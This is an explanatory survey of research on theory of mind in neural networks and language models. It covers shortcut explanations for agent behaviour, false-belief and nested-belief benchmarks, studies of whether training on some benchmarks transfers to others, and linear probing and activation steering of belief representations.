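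Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the test Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to their own criticism. One possibility is that a chimpanzee that has stumbled around wearing the red bucket expects anyone wearing a red bucket to be equally helpless. She would then be applying a rule about behaviour drawn from her own experience. Heyes (2015) nonetheless recommended the goggles method, together with control tests that use inanimate objects. Vonk (2020) noted that researchers had become more willing to attribute human-like reasoning to animals, though some remained sceptical.

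ToMnet could not take the goggles test because it never sees from an agent's position, but a network that acts in the maze could. Its designers might have it wear a red marker that blocks its view and a blue one that does not, without ever showing it another agent wearing either. If the network then treated a rival wearing a red marker as unable to see, it could not have learned this from watching rivals.

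### Tasks that seem to need a theory of mind

Aru and colleagues make a similar case about neural networks. A network can learn Go by training on Go, but they argue that no task unequivocally requires theory of mind, so nobody can train a network for it directly. Researchers instead use tasks that seem to require it, and a network may solve them in a simpler way. Nobody supposes that children acquire theory of mind by repeating the Sally-Anne test, which they take after years of dealing with people.

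The paper lists five groups of experiments with the solution that researchers had in mind and a shortcut that might also work:

| Task | Intended solution | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid food that a dominant agent can see | Work out what the dominant agent sees | Combine the positions and orientations of the agents with the position of the food |
| Predict agents in a simulated false-belief test, as ToMnet does | Distinguish the internal states of different agents | Use positions and distances |
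| Cooperate or defect in repeated games | Predict the other player's policy | Copy the other player's last move |
| Cover three landmarks with three agents | Learn which landmark each of the others intends to cover | Use the starting positions |
| Give hints in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards | Form beliefs about the other players' beliefs | Use statistical regularities in the game |

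Aru and colleagues explicitly call these possible shortcuts and do not claim that the networks used them. Showing that a network did use one takes further evidence, such as the finding that co-adapted agents in the landmark game failed with new partners. *Mind the Gap* also points out that people take shortcuts. Many psychologists distinguish an automatic, inflexible way of keeping track of other minds from a slower, more flexible one that develops later, and adults rely more on habit and general knowledge when they are busy with another task. A network that takes a shortcut is therefore not necessarily tracking other minds differently from people.

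In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that success on a task is evidence of theory of mind only if the task requires it, and that even then the model may have learned a spurious correlation. They also criticize tests of language models for making the need for theory of mind obvious. When they asked GPT-4o how many levels of belief about belief each question involved, it was nearly always right. The test didn't require the model to decide whether someone's beliefs mattered at all, which people have to do for themselves.

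### An agent that avoids watched food

The first row of the table refers to the artificial version of the chimpanzee competition that Aru and Vicente had described. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report it in full. A subordinate agent starts at the left edge of a grid. The dominant agent and one piece of food are somewhere in a block of 5×5 squares. The dominant does not learn anything. It matters only because the value of the food depends on whether the food is in its view:

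- Food that the dominant cannot see is worth 1,000 points.
- Food that it can see costs 1,000 points.
- Each step costs 0.1 points.

An episode ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps. The subordinate's network receives maps of where things are within the subordinate's view, along with the direction the dominant is facing. The network also has a memory, because the dominant and the food may drop out of view as the subordinate moves. It trained for 20 million steps.

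Labash and colleagues tested whether the task was easier to learn from a map with fixed compass directions or from a view centred on the subordinate, and whether its movements should be fixed ("go north") or centred ("go forward"). When a network only had to predict whether the dominant could see the food, the fixed map worked better. Accuracy passed 90% after four passes through the training data and approached 100% after 20, while the centred view reached about 83%. But when the subordinate had to act, only the centred view combined with centred movements worked well. That agent took the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it should not. The agent with the worst combination took only 33% of the food it could safely have eaten. This is probably because an agent with a centred view can reach food in front of it by moving forward, whereas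 the others must first work out which way they are facing.

It is difficult to rule out that the agent memorised the right response to each arrangement. With the centred view there are 25 squares for the food, 24 left for the dominant, 4 directions for the dominant to face and 11 starting squares for the subordinate, or 26,400 arrangements. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so 20 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes, enough for each arrangement to come up seven times on average. Labash and colleagues tested the agents on all possible arrangements rather than on a set kept out of training. They did hold back a fifth of the arrangements when they trained networks only to judge visibility. But with the fixed map, whether the food is in view depends only on the dominant and the food, which can be arranged in 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 ways. A random four-fifths of the full set would almost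 certainly include each of these with at least one starting square for the subordinate, so a network could pass the held-out test by memorising all 2,400, without learning a rule.

Suppose the subordinate has learned to compare two coordinates, chosen according to the direction the dominant faces. This rule would be enough to tell whether the dominant can see the food. The dominant has a 180-degree field of view and there are no obstacles, so when it faces east, it can see the food unless the food is in a column to its west. The other directions work the same way. Aru and colleagues call this kind of geometric combination a shortcut because it doesn't require representing what the dominant perceives. One could object that anybody would work out what the dominant perceives in the same way. In this grid, "the food is in front of the dominant" and "the dominant can see the food" are true in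 exactly the same cases, so no behaviour there could show which of the two the subordinate has learned.

Placing a screen between the dominant and the food would help test whether the network represents what the dominant can see or only which way it is facing, because the food would still be in front of the dominant but out of its sight. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees in the original experiments had to deal with barriers. They also trained linear probes to read from the network whether the dominant could see the food, and these worked for three of the four types of agent. However, the dominant always sees food it is facing when there are no screens, so the probes cannot distinguish seeing from facing either.

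In psychology, level 1 perspective taking means knowing what another individual sees, and level 2 means knowing how it looks to that individual. Children and chimpanzees manage level 1 tasks without being trained on them. Labash and colleagues propose the term "level 0" for the same behaviour when it follows extensive training on one task, and they claim only this level for their agents.

### A distance rule for ToMnet

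The second row of the table applies to ToMnet, which predicted that agents would carry on as before when objects swapped places out of their sight. The following analysis, which is not from Rabinowitz and colleagues, uses the details of their design to examine what distance rule would give the same predictions and how to detect whether ToMnet relied on it.

Let the distance between an agent and an object be the larger of the number of columns and the number of rows between them. An agent with a 5×5 view sees everything up to distance 2. Walls restrict its movement, but the view is a plain square window with no allowance for walls. Now compare two ways of predicting its next move after it has seen its preferred object and the object has then moved:

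- The agent acts on what it last saw, so it reacts only if the move was in view.
- The agent ignores any change more than two squares away.

Both explanations predict a reaction to a swap 1 or 2 squares away and none at 3 or more. For this agent, "in view" means "within two squares", so no arrangement of objects in these mazes can distinguish the two explanations. ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps, so it is unlikely to have memorised a response to them, but it could still have learned a rule about distance from ordinary episodes.

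Training on agents with different fields of view narrows the gap. An agent whose view is w squares wide sees (w − 1)/2 squares in each direction, so a fixed cut-off at two squares now makes mistakes:

| View | How far the agent sees | Distances at which the two-square rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 square | 2 |
| 5×5 | 2 squares | None |
| 7×7 | 3 squares | 3 |
| 9×9 | 4 squares | 3 and 4 |

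ToMnet predicted that agents with wider views would respond to more distant swaps, which a fixed cut-off cannot explain. The rule has to become "ignore any change more than r squares away", where the network estimates r for each agent from that agent's past behaviour. This is much closer to a model of another's perception, because r is a hidden property of the agent and, in these mazes, is how far the agent can see. ToMnet's agent embeddings contain some estimate of r, since they clearly separated agents with 3×3 views from those with wider ones, though they hardly distinguished 7×7 from 9×9.

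There is still no need for a variable that says where the agent thinks the blue object is. For that, what the agent believes has to depend on something other than distance. An opaque wall would do this, and so would a message. Suppose that an agent with a 5×5 view has seen the blue object and is about to go back for it:

| What happens | If the agent acts on its belief | If it ignores changes more than two squares away |
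|---|---|---|
| The object moves two squares away from the agent, behind an opaque wall | It heads for the old location | It reacts to the move |
| The object moves six squares away, and a message tells the agent where | It heads for the new location | It heads for the old location |
| The object stays where it is, but a message says that it has moved | It heads for the location in the message | It heads for the object |

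The designers would first have to give the agents a view that walls can block and a way to receive messages, and check that the agents behave as in the middle column. ToMnet would then have to predict that behavior. An observer that follows the distance rule gets all three cases wrong. In one, it predicts a reaction that doesn't happen, and in the other two it fails to predict one that does.

The observer would also need to learn that walls block sight and that agents act on messages. Otherwise, failure would show only that it didn't know these things. But if its training included swaps behind walls, it could extend the rule to "within r squares and with no wall in between", and Povinelli and Vonk's argument would apply again. A better design would teach it about walls and messages using only the star-shaped subgoal, then test it on the blue object. An observer with separate rules for the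 star would have no rule for the blue object, but one that uses sight and messages to update a single record of the agent's beliefs could get the answer right the first time.

### Matching behaviour and matching computation

People who disagree about whether a network has theory of mind may agree about the test results but mean different things by the term. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement about language models to this. Suppose a person observes an action A and uses a mental computation f to attribute a mental state M. A model receives the same A and uses f′ to give M′. One question is whether M′ = M, and another is whether f′ = f. If f′ = f, then M′ = M, but a model can also reach the same M by a different computation. Some researchers use the term more narrowly still, to mean that the person and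 the model both use a theory of how mental states cause actions and run it in reverse to infer mental states from actions, as Baker and colleagues' program does.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot programmed to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. It passes the mirror test, in which an animal with a dot on its forehead touches its own head rather than the reflection. The robot matches the behaviour by a computation that children presumably do not use, so its success does not show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

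Their other example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time it gets a product wrong, it adds the correct answer to the table, so its score keeps rising even though its method never changes. They worry that something similar happens to language models behind a company's interface, because published failures can end up in later training. They call this "training away", and so prefer tests on openly available models that stay fixed.

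A model can also succeed through a shortcut less obvious than a lookup table. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may use only the fact that forks are usually in kitchens to predict that Anne will look there. A person would give the same answer, and the model would still give it if the names were changed.

Hu and colleagues say that most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns matching behaviour (M′ = M), while most of the evidence against it comes from altered tests meant to show that the underlying computation differs (f′ ≠ f). Both sets of evidence can be right. They think evaluation should test the computation, partly because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

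Matching human computation is a stricter standard than having a mental-state model. A network could keep a variable for where Sally thinks the marble is, use it in every answer, and calculate it in a way that no brain does. It is also unclear what the human f is. Psychologists have proposed that people reason from a theory, simulate the other person's decision, or go straight from visible features to mental states. If people sometimes do the last, a network that matched them perfectly would sometimes use the kind of rule Povinelli and Vonk describe.

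## Testing whether the ability carries over

If a language model uses a shortcut to answer the Sally-Anne question, it should answer incorrectly when someone rewrites the story so that the shortcut no longer works. Researchers have checked for shortcuts by altering the classic tests and by writing harder ones. They have also trained models on some tests to see whether the models improve on others.

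### The early dispute

In 2023 Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on false-belief stories by having it complete sentences. It was right at least 90% of the time, and he suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief questions.

Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski by making small changes to the test stories. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) describes one in which a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Anyone can see the popcorn, but the model tended to answer that a person seeing the bag for the first time would expect chocolate. Ma and colleagues objected that this question also tests whether the model knows what a transparent bag reveals and whether people trust labels over their eyes. They wrote 30 versions each of two standard false-belief tests, put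 the questions in six formats (such as multiple choice and true or false), and found that three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, answered inconsistently across formats.

*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that searches for sequences of events that are hard for a particular model to follow. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on stories chosen this way. These scores are low partly because the stories were selected to be hard. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 67% on 1,066 questions from the ExploreToM dataset. Sahin and colleagues also point out that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the classic tests, so such failures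 may not distinguish models from people.

### What newer models can do

Models released since then handle simple false beliefs much more reliably. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. In every condition, GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, while GPT-4o's average ranged from 43% to about 77%.

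De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. They found that reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, were more robust to changes in the wording and the task. They think these models find the correct answer more reliably, rather than having a new kind of theory of mind.

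Questions about nested beliefs are harder. A first-order question is about what one character thinks, a second-order question is about what one character thinks another thinks, and so on. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reported that GPT-4 matched adults on questions up to the sixth order. Models did less well on *HI-TOM* (2023), a set of Sally-Anne-like stories with questions up to the fourth order. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 91% on the first-order questions and 47% on the fourth-order ones.

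A long question may require little reasoning about beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake being moved and know the others watched too, that one event gives the answer. The paper therefore counts how many different events settle the successive parts of the question (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on). Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four separate events, and 89 need no more than two. In 85% of them, the answer is the same as the answer to a shorter question or the object's final location.

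They then wrote questions in which every added character brings in a different event. Four models available in autumn 2026 answered 200 of these at each order, without instructions to reason step by step:

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
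| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat, bringing GPT-6 Sol to 42% at the fourth order and 44% at the fifth on the half of the questions that came with ordinary narratives. When models were wrong, they had often used the event that answers a shorter version of the question. People scored about 9% on the fourth and fifth orders combined, but they had to answer without rereading the story.

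### Training on some tests and trying others

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether a model that learns to pass some tests gets better at others. They used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer, and it received 1 point if the answer was correct and 0.1 for using the required layout. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so this was black-box training.

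The training questions came from three datasets. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some participants miss what others say. Hi-ToM's stories come from templates, while ExploreToM's come from the adversarial search and were rewritten as natural narratives. The researchers trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets, using 900 examples from each dataset.

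They held back two kinds of test entirely. One was OpenToM, a set of longer stories written by a language model, with questions about where characters think things are and whether they think something has become fuller or easier to reach. The other used the FANToM conversations but asked for a list of everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question.

| Training data | FANToM | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held out) | FANToM lists (held out) |
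|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 40.6% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
| None, prompted to reason step by step | 27.0% | 44.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| FANToM | 91.5% | 41.7% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| Hi-ToM | 18.5% | 82.9% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploreToM | 14.5% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 93.0% | 71.7% | 59.5% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 24.0% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
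| FANToM and ExploreToM | 91.0% | 42.5% | 79.0% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | 92.0% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Every model improved greatly on the datasets it trained on and very little on anything else. The OpenToM scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model reasoning step by step. With 600 questions, chance can move a score by about four points either way, so none of these differences is strong evidence of a real change. With further training, scores on the training datasets kept rising while scores on the others stayed flat.

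After training on FANToM, models answered over 90% of its questions correctly but were no better at listing who knew what in the same conversations. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had not learned a representation of the characters' beliefs that it could use for different questions. The rise from 20.5% also looks less impressive because these questions have only two possible answers. Before training, the model did much worse than guessing, so it must have favoured the wrong answer, and some of the gain may have come from reversing that preference.

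### The reversed difficulty curve

Sarangi and Salam consider their results on Hi-ToM the most compelling evidence that the model learned patterns in the data instead of reasoning about beliefs. They trained further models on particular orders of question and tested each model on all four:

| Orders in training | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
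| 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model trained on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which was not in its training data. Sarangi and Salam argue that a model with a real theory of mind should do worse as nesting gets deeper, so this one had probably learned a pattern in the templates that helps more on higher-order questions.

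A year later, Zhong, Lai and colleagues found such a pattern (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, 2026). Their own model also did better on Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions (above 95%) than on its first- and second-order ones (89.5%). Inspecting the data by hand, they noticed that the answer is nearly always the object's location at the moment the question's outermost character left. In "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks the tangerine is?", that character is Oliver. Answering by this rule alone scores 95% on Hi-ToM overall and 99% on the third and fourth orders, which helps explain how a small model scored 94% on questions where o3 scored 47%.

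A sound procedure could also produce the reversed curve, so the curve does not prove that the model used a shortcut. In one Hi-ToM story, Olivia moves a tangerine to the blue pantry in front of everyone, and Chloe then leaves the room and never returns. To answer where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is, a model only needs the tangerine's location when Chloe left. If nobody watches in secret or passes on information, the answer to any nested question is where the object was when all the named characters were last together. A model using this rule would track who saw what, without going through the beliefs one at a time. The more characters the question names, the earlier that moment tends to be, so the model has less of the story to follow and fewer chances to make a mistake.

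The model trained only on fourth-order questions is harder to explain this way. A procedure for finding when the characters were last together should also work with one character, but this model's first-order score fell from 65.8% before training to 35%. A cruder rule fits better, although neither paper tested it. The rule is to always name the place where the object was when the first of the story's five characters left. If nobody returns, this answer is correct whenever the question mentions that character. The chance of that is 20% if the question names one character at random, and 40%, 60% or 80% if it names two, three or four. The model's scores were 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%. They rise in much the same way but are somewhat higher, as they would be if the object sometimes stayed put after the first character left. Hi-ToM's characters can return, so the model's actual rule was probably more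 complicated.

The model trained on three orders may have learned something between the two. It scored 73.3% on first-order questions, so it cannot have relied on the first departure alone. You et al. also suspect that naming an early location can give the right answer, because GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better on their fifth-order questions than on their fourth-order ones. In those stories, the deepest belief depends on one of the earliest events.

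### Studies that found wider transfer

Lu and colleagues got more encouraging results from a similar experiment. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. A 7-billion-parameter version built for long texts improved from 18% to 94.5% on fourth-order questions, which it had not seen in training. Its score also rose from 55% to 81% on ToMi, an older set of false-belief stories that it had not trained on, and from 41% to 77% on ExploreToM stories rewritten with more detail and natural wording.

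The two studies report similar scores on unseen fourth-order questions, 94.2% and 94.5%. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence of generalisation, while Sarangi and Salam took it as evidence that the model was exploiting the templates. But Lu and colleagues also concluded that models may be able to pass these tests without working through anyone's beliefs. Their smallest model went from 24% to 86% on the fourth-order questions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model doubled its Hi-ToM score while its written reasoning became 88% shorter. Ordinary supervised training on the correct answers, without written reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

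Lu and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 92%. Accuracy was still 77% when they removed the conclusion, which often contained the answer. The reasoning clearly helped GPT-4o-mini, but a written account of a shortcut could also help another model.

Zhong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of data. They had a language model look for shortcuts in eight datasets, then tested each shortcut as a simple program with no learning. Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi failed this check or a related one for telltale wording. In ExploreToM, two rules together answer 87% of the questions. One picks the only room the story mentions, and the other picks the container it mentions last. Some of these rules are less of a problem than they seem. In ToMi, naming the final container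 is always right when the question asks where something "really" is, but that is also the correct way to answer a question about reality.

Sarangi and Salam trained only on datasets from this list and held out OpenToM, which passed the check. Lu and colleagues trained and tested on datasets from the list. Models improved in Lu and colleagues' tests but not on OpenToM, as would be expected if they had learned shortcuts that several of the listed datasets share.

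Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Sarangi and Salam had used, on datasets that passed the check. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning transferred better than supervised training on answers alone:

| Test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM second order, after first-order training only | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
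| ToMATO second order, after first-order training only | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| ToMATO, after training on OpenToM | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM, after training on OpenToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

ToMATO consists of conversations with questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge. The researchers also altered a few words in each story to change the correct answer, for example replacing "like" with "dislike". With these changes, the reinforcement-trained model's score on OpenToM fell from 89% to 81%, and the supervised model's fell from 83% to 66%.

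This is the best evidence so far that training can teach a small model something that applies beyond its training questions. But the largest gains came from training and testing on the same dataset. When the test dataset was different, the gain was only 3 points on ToMATO. It was 9 points on ExploreToM, but Zhong and colleagues had shown that simple rules do well there. They did not go beyond second-order questions because every higher-order dataset they knew of had serious shortcuts.

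The studies also use "transfer" for different things: a new order of question, the same stories in different words, a new question about the same conversation, or a dataset from other makers. All of these are new to the model, but they differ in how many regularities in the training data still hold. Model size does not explain the disagreement, since the main results on both sides include models with 7 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues' smallest model also improved greatly. None of these studies trained a frontier model. Mixing datasets was not enough either, because Sarangi and Salam's model trained on all three did no better on OpenToM than the others.

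### What passing or failing a new test can show

A model may track beliefs fairly well and still fail a new test because of its format. Suppose a model judges correctly, nine times out of ten, whether a character knows a fact. If it must list which of four characters know the fact, and the list counts only when all four judgments are right, it will get about 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the lists right. This may partly explain the poor results on FANToM's lists, although a model that had become much better at judging what each character knows should still improve somewhat.

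Failures can also come from difficulty remembering and keeping track of details. In the study by You and colleagues, people answered 42% of fourth-order questions correctly when simpler reasoning could give the same answer, but only 7% when it could not. Few psychologists would conclude that these adults lack a theory of mind. The researchers also tried splitting the task for language models. A model read each story once and recorded what happened, who saw it, and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then looked up the answer. This raised GPT-6 Sol's score on fifth-order questions from 44% with step-by-step reasoning to 90%, so the model could extract most of the relevant facts but often failed to combine them.

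*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) used a similar control in a game that depends on who knows what, replacing the story with a list of what each player knew. GPT-4.1 Mini improved from under 30% to 65% or more on two of four measures, which suggests that it had trouble working out who knew what from the story. GPT-4o Mini gained at most 13 points on any measure, so much of its difficulty must have another cause, perhaps trouble using the information.

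Success can be misleading too, because a shortcut may work in more than one dataset. Many tests use stories about objects, rooms and containers, so a rule such as "name an earlier container" may work in several of them. A good transfer score makes memorising very unlikely, but it may still come from a shortcut or from a narrow model of mental states.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

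Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. The tests measure whether a model can predict what someone will do, which Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind. They call the ability to respond sensibly to a partner's behaviour during an interaction functional theory of mind. Many open models that were good at prediction struggled to adapt, even to partners with very simple strategies. Riemer and colleagues think researchers have borrowed tests made for humans and wrongly assumed that a model that can state a prediction will also use it.

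Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, start from a similar observation, that a model may correctly infer what a character believes and then ignore this when it predicts what the character will do. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write short if-then rules linking what a character perceives to what the character does. On four benchmarks, this worked better than prompting or supervised training, and rules written by models with at least 3 billion parameters also helped GPT-4o-mini. These benchmarks still test prediction, though, without a partner who responds.

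*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a board game into a test with partners and opponents. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice gets a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each keyword those digits stand for, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords but can see all the hints and codes from earlier turns. She wins if, within eight turns, she guesses two codes or Bob gets two wrong; otherwise Alice and Bob win. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can decode using the keywords but that Eve can't work out from earlier turns.

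Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human pairs and a language model playing Eve, then replayed them with models in Bob's place. The human pairs had won 40% of their games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17%, and no other model won more than 7%. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on ExploreToM's false-belief stories, and the training brought no visible benefit in the game. As Bob, the trained and original models both lost every game, and the trained model lasted slightly fewer turns. As Eve, the trained model guessed fewer codes than the original, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

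The game also allowed a version of another classic test, in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and then says what someone else would expect to find there. The model playing Eve first guessed the keywords. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave it the real ones and asked what a second eavesdropper would have guessed. Most models' answers took into account that the second eavesdropper could not have known the real keywords. In a stricter version, the answer had to match the model's own earlier guess, and no model managed this more than 10% of the time. This is a harsh test of theory of mind, since a model could account for someone else's ignorance and still give a different set of four words.

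In a third test, Alice gave her hints and then predicted Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, but she found it about 52% of the time. They made this mistake even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random, and even when the prompt emphasised that she did not know the keywords. These models treated Eve as though she knew what Alice knew. They also failed to act on their own predictions, since Alice should choose different hints if she expects Eve to guess the code.

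The newest models in these experiments were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which were well behind the strongest systems by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Playing well also doesn't prove that an agent models its partner, since some of the reinforcement-learning agents described earlier cooperated with unfamiliar partners without modelling them. An agent that does model its partner may still play badly because it plans poorly.

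## Reading beliefs from a network's activity

Behavioural tests show only what a network does. Researchers who can record its activations can also check, usually with a linear probe, whether the activations contain information about what a character believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether a person believes a claim.

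### How a probe works

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on stories like the following. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and gave each combination two labels, one for whether Noor believes the statement and one for whether it is true:

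| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Noor believes it | It is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

The labels agree in half the cases, so a probe that detected only whether the statement is true would predict Noor's belief no better than chance.

Probing takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on each story and statement, and record its activations at the last token.
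2. Use some of the stories to train a classifier that predicts one of the labels from those activations. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining stories.
4. Compare its accuracy with baselines, such as guessing or the same classifier trained on scrambled labels.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

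Here x is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels a high probability.

Suppose x has just two numbers, which are (−1, 0.5) when Noor misses the swap and the statement says almond milk. A probe for Noor's belief with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5 gives a score of −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability that she believes the statement. A probe for the truth with w = (−1, 2) and b = 0 gives a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the statement is true. The same activations contain information about both her belief and the truth.

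### What the probes found

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe for every attention head in two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. In Mistral, the best probe for the truth of the statement was 97.8% accurate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did better, and the best was 78.3% accurate. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used the same two labels with a model that processes video, and found many heads from which a probe could read the character's belief.

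The best Mistral attention head for reading the character's belief was correct in 81% of cases when the belief was true and 76% when it was false. A head that tracked only reality would be correct in 100% of the true-belief cases and none of the false-belief cases.

The labels allow a stricter comparison, which is not from Zhu and colleagues. Suppose the activations record only two separate facts: whether the statement describes the pitcher after the swap (a) and whether Noor saw the swap (s), each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Noor believes the statement when a and s are equal. To get all four cases right, a linear probe with the score ua + vs + b would need u + v + b and b to be positive, and u + b and v + b to be negative. But each pair adds up to u + v + 2b, which cannot be both positive and negative, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

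The best head was only slightly above this limit, but its scores on the two kinds of belief were similar, at 81% and 76%. A rule that gets three cases right would score 100% on one kind and 50% on the other. This is some evidence that the model combines what Noor saw with what the statement says.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish the four combinations of labels, and the best head reached 79.0%, where chance is 25%. This is weaker evidence about Noor's belief, because each combination corresponds to one row of the table, and a four-way linear probe can identify every row from a and s alone.

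### Shifting activations along a probe's direction

To test whether these signals affect answers, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the stories:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction given by a probe's weights, σ is now the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the size of the change. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on questions about what the character believes. The last column counts the scenarios in which Mistral answered both versions correctly.

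| Direction of the change | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last direction had the largest effect, and it also helped on other tasks. When the researchers applied it to the ToMi stories, accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 64% to 71%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

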